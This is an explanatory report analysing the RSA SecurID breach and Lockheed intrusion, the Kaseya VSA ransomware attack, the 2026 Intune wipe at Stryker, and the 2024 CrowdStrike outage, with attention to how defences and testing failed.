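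A Lockheed source familiar with the company's response gave WIRED a very different account. The source said Lockheed watched the intruders enter SecurID codes in real time and confirmed that the employees concerned still had their tokens. Lockheed then replaced those tokens, and the intruders kept trying codes from the old ones.

This is strong evidence that the intruders could compute codes. Recording what an employee typed might have given them one or two, but not a continuing supply from tokens that nobody was using any more. The evidence does not prove where the seeds came from, because Lockheed's own server also held copies. Lockheed's investigators traced the seeds to the RSA breach. General Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, supported the link in 2012, when he told a Senate committee that the breach had led to attackers with "counterfeit credentials" victimising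 at least one defence contractor.

The intruders very probably used RSA's data against Lockheed. Lockheed had some interest in blaming a supplier, but Coviello's 2011 admission was against RSA's interest and he made it while the investigation was fresh, so it is more persuasive than his denial ten years later. It is much less certain that the intruders had the seeds of all 40 million tokens.

### How Lockheed noticed intruders with valid logins

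Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cyber security strategies, described the attack at a conference in 2013. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the intruders broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers and then entered Lockheed's network as an authenticated user. "We almost missed it because they looked like a normal user," Adegbite said.

The intruders gave themselves away by repeatedly trying to open resources that the account had no permission to use, which an employee who knew her job would have had little reason to do. Lockheed's security team watched them for a while to learn their methods, then shut them out before they removed any sensitive data.

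The token could not have stopped the intruders, since the codes they entered were correct. Lockheed relied instead on limits to what each account could open, and on people who noticed when someone was repeatedly refused access. If every employee had been able to open everything, the intruders would have made no failed attempts for anyone to detect. An intruder who knew exactly which files the employee normally used might also have gone undetected.

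Few of RSA's 30,000 customers had a security team like Lockheed's, which had spent years developing ways to follow intruders through its network. Even Lockheed banned remote access for a week and issued new tokens to all its employees after the attack, according to Softpedia's *RSA Offers to Replace All SecurID Tokens Following Lockheed Martin Attack*.

### Replacing the tokens

In March, Joe Tucci, chief executive of RSA's parent company EMC, had suggested replacing every token, but RSA did not have nearly enough in stock, and the breach had forced it to stop production. It began with defence customers. In June, RSA extended the offer, though less widely than some headlines implied, mainly to companies that used SecurID to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. It offered businesses with large numbers of consumers, such as banks, extra checks for suspicious logins and transactions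 instead. Alexander said the Defense Department had to replace all its RSA tokens.

EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to investors, records a charge of $66.3 million for expanding the programme. The charge was about a third of RSA's revenue for the quarter, but only about 1.4% of EMC's total revenue. It cut RSA's gross profit margin to 34.6%, from 69.1% a year earlier. At the end of June, EMC held $81.3 million in reserve, or roughly $2 for each of the 40 million tokens, so it presumably did not expect to replace them all.

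EMC blamed the expense on customers' concerns after press coverage of the Lockheed attack and other break-ins. Its figures don't include the time customers spent distributing new tokens or their losses from suspending remote access. RSA's sales barely suffered at first, with revenue that quarter 13% higher than a year before (EMC, 2011).

### Logins without a shared secret

SecurID's server must hold the same secret as the token. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement, and a reader commenting on Ullrich's article in 2011 expected customers to switch to it. Today's security keys, small devices that connect to a laptop or phone, use public-key cryptography, as do passkeys, which are built into phones and computers.

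When an employee registers a security key, the device creates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays in the device, and the login server receives only the public key. To log her in, the server sends a new random number. She touches the device, which uses the private key to sign the random number and the website's address. The server checks the signature with the public key.

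The public key can check a signature but cannot produce one, so a thief who copied the server's whole database still couldn't log in as anyone on it. The manufacturer doesn't need a copy of the private key either, so attackers who broke in there would find no store of secrets like RSA's seed warehouse. An attacker would gain little by recording what the employee types, because the next login requires a signature on a different number. A signature she makes on a fake website also fails on the real one, because it covers the wrong address.

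RSA kept seeds partly so customers could recover from a failure. With security keys, an employee can register a spare device, or an administrator can cancel a lost one and register a replacement. Some passkey services instead copy private keys between a person's devices through the supplier's cloud. They usually encrypt the keys so the supplier cannot read them, but millions of logins then depend on one company's encryption and on how it handles people who are locked out of their accounts.

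Customers also have to trust the manufacturer to build the device properly. If a faulty design produced predictable private keys, every customer would have the same weakness and few could detect it. The customer's own login server still controls which public key is assigned to which employee. An intruder who controls that server can register his own device under an employee's name, and a caller who fools the help desk may be able to do the same.

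Many organisations also use one central login service to confirm employees' identities to their email, files and other applications. An intruder who steals that service's signing key can forge these confirmations without the employee's login device. The attackers in the SolarWinds case abused identity systems of this kind to reach email, and better login devices would not have stopped them at that stage.

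## Kaseya VSA and Stryker: management consoles turned against the machines they manage

An intruder who controls a management console can send commands to every machine connected to it, whereas one with RSA's stolen seeds could impersonate only one employee at a time, with only that employee's access. On 2 July 2021, criminals took over servers running Kaseya VSA, an RMM product that many MSPs use, and spread ransomware through those servers, encrypting victims' files so that they could demand money for the key. On 11 March 2026, attackers with administrator access to Microsoft Intune, a service for managing laptops and phones, erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker.

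### Why the attackers didn't have to break into each machine

An attacker who controls the console doesn't have to break into each laptop separately and risk alerting someone with every failed attempt. The client programs on the laptops accept his orders because the orders come from the genuine console. These programs also start the connection to the console themselves, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't protect the laptops. Unlike the SolarWinds attack, the Kaseya and Stryker attacks didn't require any change to the supplier's code.

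The console also shows an intruder which machines he has captured and, at an MSP, which client each one belongs to. In *Independence Day* (2021), its analysis of the Kaseya attack, Sophos found that the criminals had adjusted their attacks to the size of the organisation. It concluded that they could tell an MSP's individual clients from larger organisations.

### Getting into a VSA server without a password

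Kaseya's customers could run a VSA server themselves (an on-premises installation) or use one that Kaseya ran in its cloud. An MSP's server had to communicate with client programs in many offices, so MSPs often made their servers reachable from the internet, which also exposed them to attackers.

Each client program identified itself to the server with its own credentials. According to *CVE-2021-30116*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database of software flaws, a download page on the VSA server exposed some of these credentials without requiring a login. An attacker could use them to get past the server's login checks. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of volunteers who find and report software flaws, had found this problem three months before the attack. Sterk (2022), in *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case*, traced the attack to a serious design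 flaw in how VSA's client program proved its identity to the server.

An administrator's strong password was no defence against this, because the attackers never had to enter it.

The attackers used at least one more flaw. Breedijk (2021), in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure*, counted two, one of which DIVD had reported to Kaseya. ITPro's *Kaseya patches VSA flaws exploited in REvil ransomware attack* counted three, but those were the flaws Kaseya fixed in its emergency update, and not all of them were necessarily exploited. Breedijk's count is probably better, because he led DIVD's work on the case. The security company Tenable noted that investigators at Huntress, another security company, had revised their early view of how the attackers got the server to run their code.

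### How ransomware went out as a routine task

The attackers belonged to REvil, a criminal operation whose developers supplied ransomware to partners, who carried out the attacks. They struck on a Friday afternoon before the Independence Day weekend in the United States, when many of the victims' staff had already left. Sophos reconstructed what happened on the Windows machines:

1. The VSA server sent each client program a task, together with a file whose contents the attackers had disguised by encoding them.
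2. The client program saved the file in its working folder and waited. On the machine that Sophos describes, the wait was about an hour and a half. The length varied between victims, apparently because each server chose it at random.
3. The client program then tried to turn off the main protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. These included the scanning of files and scripts, the protection against ransomware and the reports that Defender sends to Microsoft.
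4. It decoded the file and ran the result with the same high privileges it had itself.
5. This new program installed an old but genuine Microsoft antivirus program with a known weakness and made it load the attackers' code. The encryption therefore ran inside a program that Microsoft had signed.

Technicians sometimes have to change Defender's settings on many machines at once, so the client program already had the ability to weaken Defender, and the attackers used it against the laptops.

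About two hours passed between the first exploitation of a VSA server and the first encryption, mostly because of the deliberate wait. The wait may have helped the attackers by letting the task reach more machines before the first victims raised the alarm. Kaseya shut down its own cloud service and told customers to turn off their VSA servers, which Breedijk called "the nuclear option". He said the warning came too late for some. Turning off a server stopped it from sending more tasks but could not recall a task that a laptop had already received.

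Sophos also saw no sign that the attackers tried to steal data or that the ransomware deleted the backup copies Windows keeps of changed files, though ransomware groups commonly do both. It attributed the lack of data theft to the scale of the attack. Many security products treat deletion of those backup copies as a sign of ransomware.

### Folders that antivirus software was told to ignore

Much of what management software does resembles the suspicious behaviour that antivirus scanners look for. The client program receives new files from a remote server and runs them with high privileges, often while nobody is at the keyboard. A scanner might block a security fix during installation or quarantine a technician's script. Suppliers therefore ask customers for antivirus exclusions, which tell the scanner to ignore particular folders or programs.

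Sophos reports that Kaseya required customers to exclude two kinds of folder from antivirus scanning when they set up VSA. One held the application, and the other was the working folder where the client program stored files for its tasks. The attackers' file arrived in the working folder, so the scanner ignored it if the customer had followed the instructions.

Excluding the working folder was riskier than excluding the application folder. Files in an application folder mostly change only when the supplier issues an update, so an unfamiliar program there is unusual. A working folder receives new programs all the time, and the exclusion covered anything the server sent there.

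The exclusions were only partly to blame for the attack. The attackers had also encoded their file, which would have made it hard for a scanner to recognise, and they tried to turn Defender off before decoding it. According to Sophos, a number of antivirus products still detected the ransomware. Sophos also says that its own protection against unauthorised encryption ignores folder exclusions and would have blocked the attack. The company has an interest in promoting its product, but its reasoning is sound, because the exclusions covered the folders where the attack began and the ransomware had to encrypt files wherever the victims kept their documents.

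### From fewer than 60 customers to about 1,500 businesses

Kaseya said in the days after the attack that the criminals had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers, all of whom ran their own VSA servers. Many were MSPs, and Kaseya estimated that the ransomware reached fewer than 1,500 businesses through them. At the upper end of both estimates, that is an average of about 25 businesses for each compromised customer.

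Other counts are close to these. In a statement quoted in Blockchain Group's *Kaseya Raced to Patch Before Ransomware Disaster*, Kaseya's chief executive, Fred Voccola, referred to "the 50 or so customers" that had been breached. Sterk put the number of infected organisations at more than 1,500. The true number may be somewhat above Kaseya's limit, because Kaseya had an interest in a low figure and DIVD had no obvious interest in a high one.

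The attackers claimed on their blog that they had infected more than a million devices, but no independent count supports this. A million devices among 1,500 businesses would be more than 650 each, which is implausible for the small firms that typically hire MSPs. The attackers were also trying to sell a single key for all the victims for $70 million, and a higher count would have made that price look more reasonable. They demanded $45,000 from most individual victims, rising to $90,000 after a week. If 1,500 businesses had each paid the lower sum, the total would have been $67.5 million, close to the price of the single key.

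The attack could have been much larger. DIVD had scanned the internet for VSA servers in April and found more than 2,000 MSPs. If each had 25 clients, that would be 50,000 businesses, and DIVD thought there could be millions of victims. The number of Kaseya customers the criminals compromised was at most 3% of the number of MSPs DIVD had found. The quick shutdown probably kept the number down, though the attackers may have prepared for only a limited number of servers.

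Small businesses could do little to protect themselves. A dental practice that hired an MSP might never have heard of Kaseya, and it could not have inspected the VSA server or decided when to update it. The MSP it would have called for help was dealing with the same attack at its other clients.

Suppliers to MSPs remain attractive targets. In October 2026 ConnectWise, which sells software to MSPs, suspended its Cloud Backup service. MSPs said an attacker had used compromised credentials to get into Microsoft 365 accounts (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise compromise to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it said had used AI agents to work faster.

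### DIVD's warning and the unfinished patches

Wietse Boonstra, a researcher at DIVD, discovered the flaws in early April 2021. *Kaseya VSA Disclosure* (Oudshoorn, 2021) gives most of the later dates, and CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang* adds the planned release date for on-premises customers.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | DIVD informs Kaseya |
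| 10 April | Kaseya begins to issue its first patch |
| 8 May | Kaseya issues a second patch |
| 4 June | DIVD gives Kaseya a list of the VSA servers it has identified |
| 26 June | Kaseya fixes the credentials flaw on its own cloud servers |
| 2 July | REvil attacks on-premises servers |
| 7 July | Kaseya's planned date for releasing the same fix to on-premises customers |

By the day of the attack, on-premises customers could install fixes for four of the seven flaws that DIVD had reported, but not for the credentials flaw. The attackers struck 87 days after DIVD's report and five days before the planned release of a fix for that flaw. Victor Gevers, DIVD's chairman, wrote that weekend that "the patches were made and prepared for distribution".

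Kaseya's cloud customers most likely escaped the attack because they already had the patch, though the attackers may never have tried the cloud servers. If the patch did protect these customers, closing one flaw was enough to stop an attack that relied on at least two, even though DIVD had not known about the other.

The 11 days between the cloud release and the planned on-premises release are harder to judge. Trying a fix on a supplier's own servers first is a sensible way to find mistakes before they reach customers. But a staged rollout leaves the later groups exposed for longer, and here the delay was decisive. Kaseya could update its cloud servers itself, but each on-premises customer would still have had to install the fix after 7 July, and some would surely have been slow to do so.

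DIVD did not blame Kaseya for the delay. Breedijk called the company's response "on point and timely" and said that Kaseya had let DIVD check the first two patches before releasing them. His praise is persuasive because DIVD had no commercial reason to protect Kaseya, although it was still working with the company when he wrote. Sterk was more critical in a later account, writing that VSA contained a lot of "technical debt", meaning old shortcuts in the code that nobody had fixed. Kaseya may have responded well to DIVD's report even though its product was badly built.

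The warning did some good, though it did not prevent the attack. According to Sterk, one of the flaws Kaseya had already fixed would have let REvil attack more efficiently.

DIVD did not warn VSA's users in April. Breedijk defended this by comparing the flaw to a trick for opening and starting an expensive car. Publishing the trick would lead to thefts, and a letter to every owner would soon leak. Even a vague mention of the part of the car involved might be enough for a thief. Breedijk concluded that the researcher should tell the manufacturer, who can also consider whether owners should keep their cars behind closed doors in the meantime.

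He was right about the technical details, but the secrecy deserved more attention. Kaseya could have advised customers to restrict which internet addresses could reach their VSA servers. This is common advice for any management server, so it need not have revealed that a particular flaw existed. By early June, Kaseya also had DIVD's list of exposed servers and could have contacted their owners privately. Many MSPs would probably have ignored the advice, since such restrictions are a nuisance for an MSP with clients in hundreds of offices, but any that followed it would have been much harder to attack.

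### How the victims got the decryption key

On 21 July, 19 days after the attack, Kaseya obtained a decryption key that worked for all the victims. It said the key came from a "trusted third party" and denied paying a ransom. Kaseya then helped affected customers use the key.

In September, the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had secretly obtained the key from REvil's servers and held it for almost three weeks. The FBI was planning an operation against the group and did not want to alert it. REvil's websites went offline in mid-July, before the operation began. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau had made such decisions with other agencies, and that it took time to test a decryption tool before giving it to victims.

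Both reasons are serious, but the delay was expensive for small businesses, which could not wait three weeks for their files. Many had already restored their computers from backups or rebuilt them by the time the key arrived. No victim could have planned on getting a key. In the Stryker attack, no key existed because the attackers erased the data instead of encrypting it.

### Stryker: a lost-laptop feature used on the whole company

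Stryker, a Michigan company with 56,000 employees in 61 countries, makes surgical equipment, implants and hospital beds. Its administrators used Intune to manage the company's devices from a single website. Intune's remote wipe function lets an administrator erase a lost laptop the next time it connects to the internet.

On 11 March 2026 the attackers used this function on Stryker's devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported it the same day, citing a single anonymous source and online posts by people claiming to be Stryker employees, who said they had been told to uninstall Intune urgently. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays a fuller account from a source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. According to this source, the attackers compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator,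 the most powerful kind of account in Microsoft's business cloud. They then sent wipe commands between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC (1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters).

Some employees also lost the contents of their own phones. Companies often require staff who read work email on a personal phone to enrol it in the management system. An Irish employee told the *Irish Examiner* that anyone with Outlook on a personal phone had the phone wiped. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that the attackers had also defaced the employee login page.

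A group called Handala claimed responsibility and described the attack as retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The security company Palo Alto Networks links the group to Iran's intelligence ministry. REvil needed its victims to believe they could recover their files, because otherwise nobody would pay. Handala apparently wanted destruction and publicity, so it had no such reason for restraint.

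### 80,000 devices or 200,000?

Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. Stryker did not give a number in its filings to investors.

The lower figure is more credible, though it depends on one unnamed person. It is about 1.4 devices per employee, which is reasonable for a company where many people have a laptop and a phone. Handala's figure would be about 3.6 per employee. The group also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, according to TechRadar.

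Even at the lower figure, the attackers erased an average of more than 400 devices a minute for three hours.

Beyond the laptops, the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, as Stryker acknowledged in its *Customer Updates* (2026). Some hospitals had to reschedule operations because shipments of personalised implants were late. Stryker reported in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), an amended notice to investors, that it was fully operational again by 9 April. It also said that the attack had materially affected its operations and its results for the quarter, but probably not its forecast for the year.

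Stryker's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), gives some idea of the attack's cost. Higher manufacturing and supply chain costs reduced the company's gross profit margin by two percentage points, equivalent to about $120 million on that quarter's sales. Stryker said this was mainly because of idle production time after the attack. The figure includes some unrelated costs and leaves out some costs of the attack, such as restoring the devices.

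Stryker's management console could reach only the devices enrolled in it. Stryker said that its medical products were unaffected and that many of them run on separate systems with no connection to its internal Microsoft network. The Kaseya attack, unlike the wipe at Stryker, spread from one company to another because clients' computers were enrolled in the MSPs' VSA servers.

### What is still unknown about the entry

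Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers obtained the first administrator's account. They could have tricked an employee into revealing a password, stolen a session from a computer where the administrator was already signed in, or bought the credentials from another criminal. Researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said such an attack required the rights of an Intune administrator or a Global Administrator. Cisco's Talos researchers said only that the attackers had "likely" reached the Intune console, according to TechTarget.

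Stryker said in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 11 March that it had no indication of ransomware or malware. It corrected this in a later *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on 23 March, after investigators found that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker stressed that the file could not spread. The many articles that describe the attack as free of malware are therefore out of date on this point.

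The company has not said where the file was, when the attackers put it there or how long they had been inside. These details affect which defenses would have helped. If the attackers signed in with a phished password and sent the wipe commands an hour later, stronger login devices might have stopped them. If they had spent weeks on an administrator's computer, they could perhaps have used the administrator's own sessions, however strong the login was. Stryker also hasn't disclosed whether its settings required a second administrator to approve a wipe, as CISA and Microsoft have since recommended. In May it told investors the investigation was still open.

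### Why malware detection had little to detect

Antivirus and EDR products on a laptop mostly check for harmful programs and for ordinary programs that behave harmfully. The Kaseya attack involved both. A new program appeared on each machine, and then a process began encrypting the user's documents at high speed. The attackers tried to hide this activity, but some products still detected it.

The wipe at Stryker left far fewer signs of an attack. The order came from Microsoft's genuine service over the usual encrypted connection, and the device carried it out with a reset function built into its operating system. The same thing happens when a company wipes a laptop that an employee has reported missing, so security software that blocked such orders would also stop companies from wiping stolen laptops. Techzine's *Major warning* reported that CISA considered the attack difficult to detect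 because it used legitimate management tools.

The wipe commands did not depend on the malicious file being present on the 80,000 devices, and once the attackers had a Global Administrator account, removing the file would not have revoked their access to it. Software that detected the file in time might still have exposed the intruders before they acted.

A company of Stryker's size might wipe a few devices on a normal night, but these commands went to thousands. No single laptop could detect that pattern. It was visible only in the central service's records, which also showed the creation of a new Global Administrator account shortly before. Stopping the commands required either someone watching those records at one in the morning or an automatic limit, which the attackers may have been able to change with their new account.

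## CrowdStrike, July 2024: how a detection rule crashed millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 a new attack-detection rule from CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers (2024) told a House of Representatives subcommittee that one of the company's content updates had caused the outage. Microsoft examined crash reports from affected machines and attributed the crashes to a programming error by CrowdStrike.

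According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the rule targeted malicious named pipes that the company had recently seen in attacks. A named pipe is a channel through which programs exchange data, often on the same computer. Ordinary Windows programs use named pipes constantly, but so do the tools that intruders use to control hacked machines. One such tool is Cobalt Strike, which the SolarWinds attackers installed on a few chosen servers.

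### Slow code and fast detection content

CrowdStrike sends its client programs both new code and new detection content, and in July 2024 it handled the two very differently.

CrowdStrike delivers code as a new version of the client program. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each version goes through automated and manual tests, then is released to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers can run the newest version or either of the previous two, and can choose differently for different groups of machines. Each version must also pass Microsoft's certification tests for Windows drivers.

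Detection content consists of rules and goes out much more often. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2024), a summary of the hearing, quotes Meyers as saying that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates every day. The July update went to all customers in one session. A program called the Content Validator checked new rules before release. Customers could not delay the rules as they could new versions of the client program, so a hospital that kept an older version on its most important servers still got new rules at the same time as everyone else.

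Microsoft's certification had a similar gap. CrowdStrike says the tests use the detection content current at the time, so they can't cover later rules.

Releasing detection rules quickly makes sense because attackers often change their methods, and a rule delayed by weeks of testing may come too late for the attack that prompted it. But light testing is safe only if a bad rule can do limited harm, such as missing an attack or raising a false alarm. CrowdStrike seems to have assumed the harm would be limited, since it says it designed the component that reads the rules to handle faulty content.

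### A rule that needed a 21st value

CrowdStrike's engineers write detection rules by filling in templates contained in the client program. Each template has a fixed set of fields for one kind of activity. A field can hold a specific criterion or a wildcard, which accepts any value.

Version 7.11 of the client program, released in February 2024, added a template for rules about named pipes and similar channels. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis found that the file defining the template listed 21 fields, but the code that collected information about each pipe supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule CrowdStrike sent out for the template during that time had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the client program never had to look up the 21st value.

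A smaller example shows what went wrong. Suppose that a client program collects three values about each new pipe, but the template has a fourth field by mistake:

| | Pipe's name | Program that created it | User's account | Program's folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values collected | print-jobs | Word processor | Maria | (no fourth value) |
| Old rule | starts with "x7" | any | any | any |
| New rule | any | any | any | Temp |

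With the old rule, the client program checks the pipe's name, finds that it doesn't start with "x7" and carries on. The new rule looks for programs that run from the Temp folder, so the client program has to fetch the fourth value. It counts from the start of the list to the fourth place, but the list has only three values. Nothing in memory marks the end of the list, so the program reads whatever comes next. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.

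Reading past the end of a list sometimes returns only a meaningless value. In Falcon the effect was worse because each entry in the list was the address of a piece of text stored elsewhere in memory. The crash record that CrowdStrike published shows 20 valid addresses followed by a number that wasn't one. The client program had stored its record of the first value right after the list, so it mistook part of that record for a 21st address. It then tried to read text at that address, where there was no usable memory.

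On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for the template, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. A computer that received the rules crashed the next time Windows notified the client program of activity the template covered.

The July file had the number of fields that CrowdStrike's own definition required, and the client program had been mismatched with that definition since February. CrowdStrike's shorter explanations are less precise and suggest that the file was malformed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) states that the client program expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, and Meyers told the subcommittee about "an extra input". InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike’s Congressional Hearing?* quotes his comparison with moving a chess piece to a place where the board has no square.

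Outsiders can confirm only part of CrowdStrike's account. Microsoft found the same out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver and evidence that the driver had read the file, but did not trace how the file led to the faulty read. The information about the tests and the validator comes from CrowdStrike. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competing security company, said he didn't think CrowdStrike was being fully transparent, but he did not point to an error in the analysis. The account is probably right about the fault, because it fits the crash records and is unflattering to CrowdStrike.

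### The checks that missed it

CrowdStrike could have caught the mismatch most easily when it built version 7.11. The build tools could have counted the fields in the definition and the values in the code, and stopped the build because the numbers differed. CrowdStrike had no such compile-time check until it wrote one on the day of the outage.

The template then went through 12 automated test cases, which covered every supported version of Windows. They checked whether information about pipes passed through the template correctly and whether suspicious activity raised an alert. CrowdStrike's staff had chosen the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field of every rule, so none of the 12 cases read the missing value.

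On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test to measure how a template affects busy computers. The test used a rule that matched any possible value. Such a rule creates a heavy load, but it did not require the client program to look for a specific 21st value.

The template's record on customers' computers was also misleading. CrowdStrike released four rules for it between 5 March and 24 April, and all of them worked. The company later cited these successes as one reason it had trusted the July rules. But all four had a wildcard in the 21st field, so no number of similar rules would have tested that field.

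The Content Validator passed the faulty rule because it checked the rule against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields. The tool engineers used to write rules relied on the same definition, so the validator could detect a rule that departed from the definition but not a mismatch between the definition and the client program.

The client program could still have prevented the crash by checking that the list had a 21st place before reading it (a bounds check). It did check whether the number it read as an address was zero, a common sign of a missing value, but the number was not zero. Out-of-bounds reads like this one ranked sixth among common software weaknesses in 2024, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper that argues for using mathematical proof to check software.

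CrowdStrike also released the new rules without first running them in a real client program. A test on one of its own Windows machines would probably have caused a crash within minutes, because Windows programs use named pipes all the time. A staged rollout would also have exposed the fault, but only by crashing some customers' machines. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* criticized CrowdStrike for practically not testing the update. That criticism is fair for the new rules, but CrowdStrike had tested the template repeatedly.

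Mark Green, who chaired the House committee, asked whether an AI or a person had decided to release the update. Meyers replied that AI had made no decision in the process and that the release was part of the company's standard procedure.

The failures that led to the outage had common causes, though CrowdStrike's description of them as a "confluence" of issues makes them sound like bad luck. The 12 test cases and the four earlier rules all had a wildcard in the same field, the stress test accepted any value, and the validator relied on the same definition as the engineers. Passing all of these checks was therefore not much better evidence that a rule was safe than passing one.

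### Why the computers kept crashing

CrowdStrike's driver read from the invalid address while running in kernel mode, where a driver's crash brings down the whole computer. Windows deliberately stops the machine and shows a blue error screen, because other parts of the kernel may depend on work the driver left unfinished, and continuing could damage more data.

The client program could not catch this error and continue. Windows drivers usually catch errors with a mechanism called try-except, but the crash record contains Windows' standard description of the fault, a reference to invalid system memory that "cannot be protected by try-except". So the program had to check the length of the list before reading from it.

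Restarting, which usually resolves a crash, did not fix many of the computers because the client program had saved the new rules to disk. After each restart, Falcon's driver read the saved rules and crashed the computer again when it next had to check a named pipe. Many machines repeated this cycle, known as a boot loop. The driver loads early during startup to help detect attacks, so there was little time for a repair to arrive before the next crash.

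### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a corrected one at 05:27, 78 minutes later. An average of more than 100,000 computers crashed for each minute the file was available. Computers that were off or offline for the whole period were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

heise online thought CrowdStrike had reacted far too late, given that the crashes began almost immediately. A faster response would have helped, but only up to a point. If the file spread at a steady rate, withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left about a million computers crashed.

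The corrected file came through the same update channel, so a computer had to stay running long enough to download it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines, preferably on a wired network, which connects considerably faster than wifi. If the download finished before the next crash, the machine recovered. On 23 July CrowdStrike added the faulty file to a list of known bad files in its cloud service, which could also recover some machines with a strong connection. On the other machines, someone had to remove the file manually.

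Kaseya had the same problem with the tasks that laptops had already received when it told customers to turn off their VSA servers.

### Why it didn't help that the file was data

CrowdStrike has said repeatedly that the faulty file was configuration data, not code. The file's name caused some confusion because it ended in ".sys", as the names of Windows drivers usually do. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, which makes the argument most fully, says that the company's driver has no interpreter that could run an arbitrary program from such a file, and that the files contain only configuration data and inputs to rules already built into the code.

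This helps protect against attack, because an intruder who could tamper with such a file would have far fewer options than one who could send new code. CrowdStrike also says that its own analysis and an outside review found that attackers could not exploit the July fault.

The safeguard did not prevent the outage, because a program's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. The faulty code had been on customers' computers for months, but the new rule made it read the 21st place, past the end of the list, for the first time. Because the code ran in kernel mode, this crashed the machine. Customers who were slow to install new code gained little protection, since the fault dated from February and the new rule arrived everywhere at once.

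Two other companies later had similar outages. In June 2025 Google Cloud changed a policy setting and left some fields blank by mistake. According to Google's incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the change reached every region within seconds and made the software that read it crash repeatedly. Google had released the code behind the crash one region at a time, but no policy had used the faulty part during that rollout.

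In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sent an oversized data file to all the machines in its network. The file listed the characteristics, called features, that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a post-mortem quoted by Willison (2025) that, after a change to its permissions, a database put multiple entries into the file. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that the software could load at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The file exceeded the limit and the software failed. Google and Cloudflare had the advantage of running the failed software on their own servers, whereas CrowdStrike had to repair its customers' computers.

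### What CrowdStrike changed

By 6 August 2024 CrowdStrike had made or scheduled corrections for each of the failed checks.

| Correction | Timing | Likely effect on the July rule |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools compare the number of fields with the number of values | In use from 27 July | Would have exposed the mismatch in February |
| Client program supplies all 21 values | General release due by 9 August | The rule would have worked |
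| Client program checks the list's length before reading | Added 25 July, general release due by 9 August | The rule would not have crashed the computer |
| Tests put a specific criterion in every field | Done by 6 August | A test machine would have crashed before version 7.11 went out |
| Validator rejects rules that need more values than the client program supplies | Due by 19 August | CrowdStrike would have blocked the rule |
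| CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release | Done by 6 August | A test machine would probably have crashed on or before 19 July |
| Rules go to small groups of machines first | Done by 6 August | Fewer customers would have received the rule |

When asked at the hearing what else had changed, Meyers said that testing and the phased rollout were the primary change. The bounds check deserves as much attention, because it protects the computer even when every earlier check misses the mistake. But it covers only this kind of mistake, so a rule could still fail in another way, such as by blocking a program that a company needs.

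CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the company now tests every release of detection content by the same principles as its core software. It also says the client program can detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode, a limited form of Windows that loads few drivers. This addresses the boot loop, provided the recovery feature runs before the faulty component crashes the machine. CrowdStrike has hired outside companies to review its code and procedures, but the public evidence for these improvements is still mostly its own account.

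Customers can now keep chosen machines on a particular version of the detection content. This protects those machines from faulty new rules but delays their protection against new attacks.

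## What the CrowdStrike outage did, and why recovery was slow

The faulty rule grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel operations and disrupted emergency phone lines. Yet according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), posted the next day, the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

### Why less than 1% of machines was enough

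Falcon runs mostly on organisations' computers, not home computers. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Microsoft attributed the outage's broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by businesses that run critical services.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, estimated that the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that these included every airline on the list and about three-quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks.

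Falcon also runs on servers, and thousands of people may depend on a single server. If the server that assigns crews to flights crashes, an airline can't fly normally even if all its office laptops work. The timing made matters worse in the United States. The faulty file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office laptops were off but hospital computers and airline servers were running.

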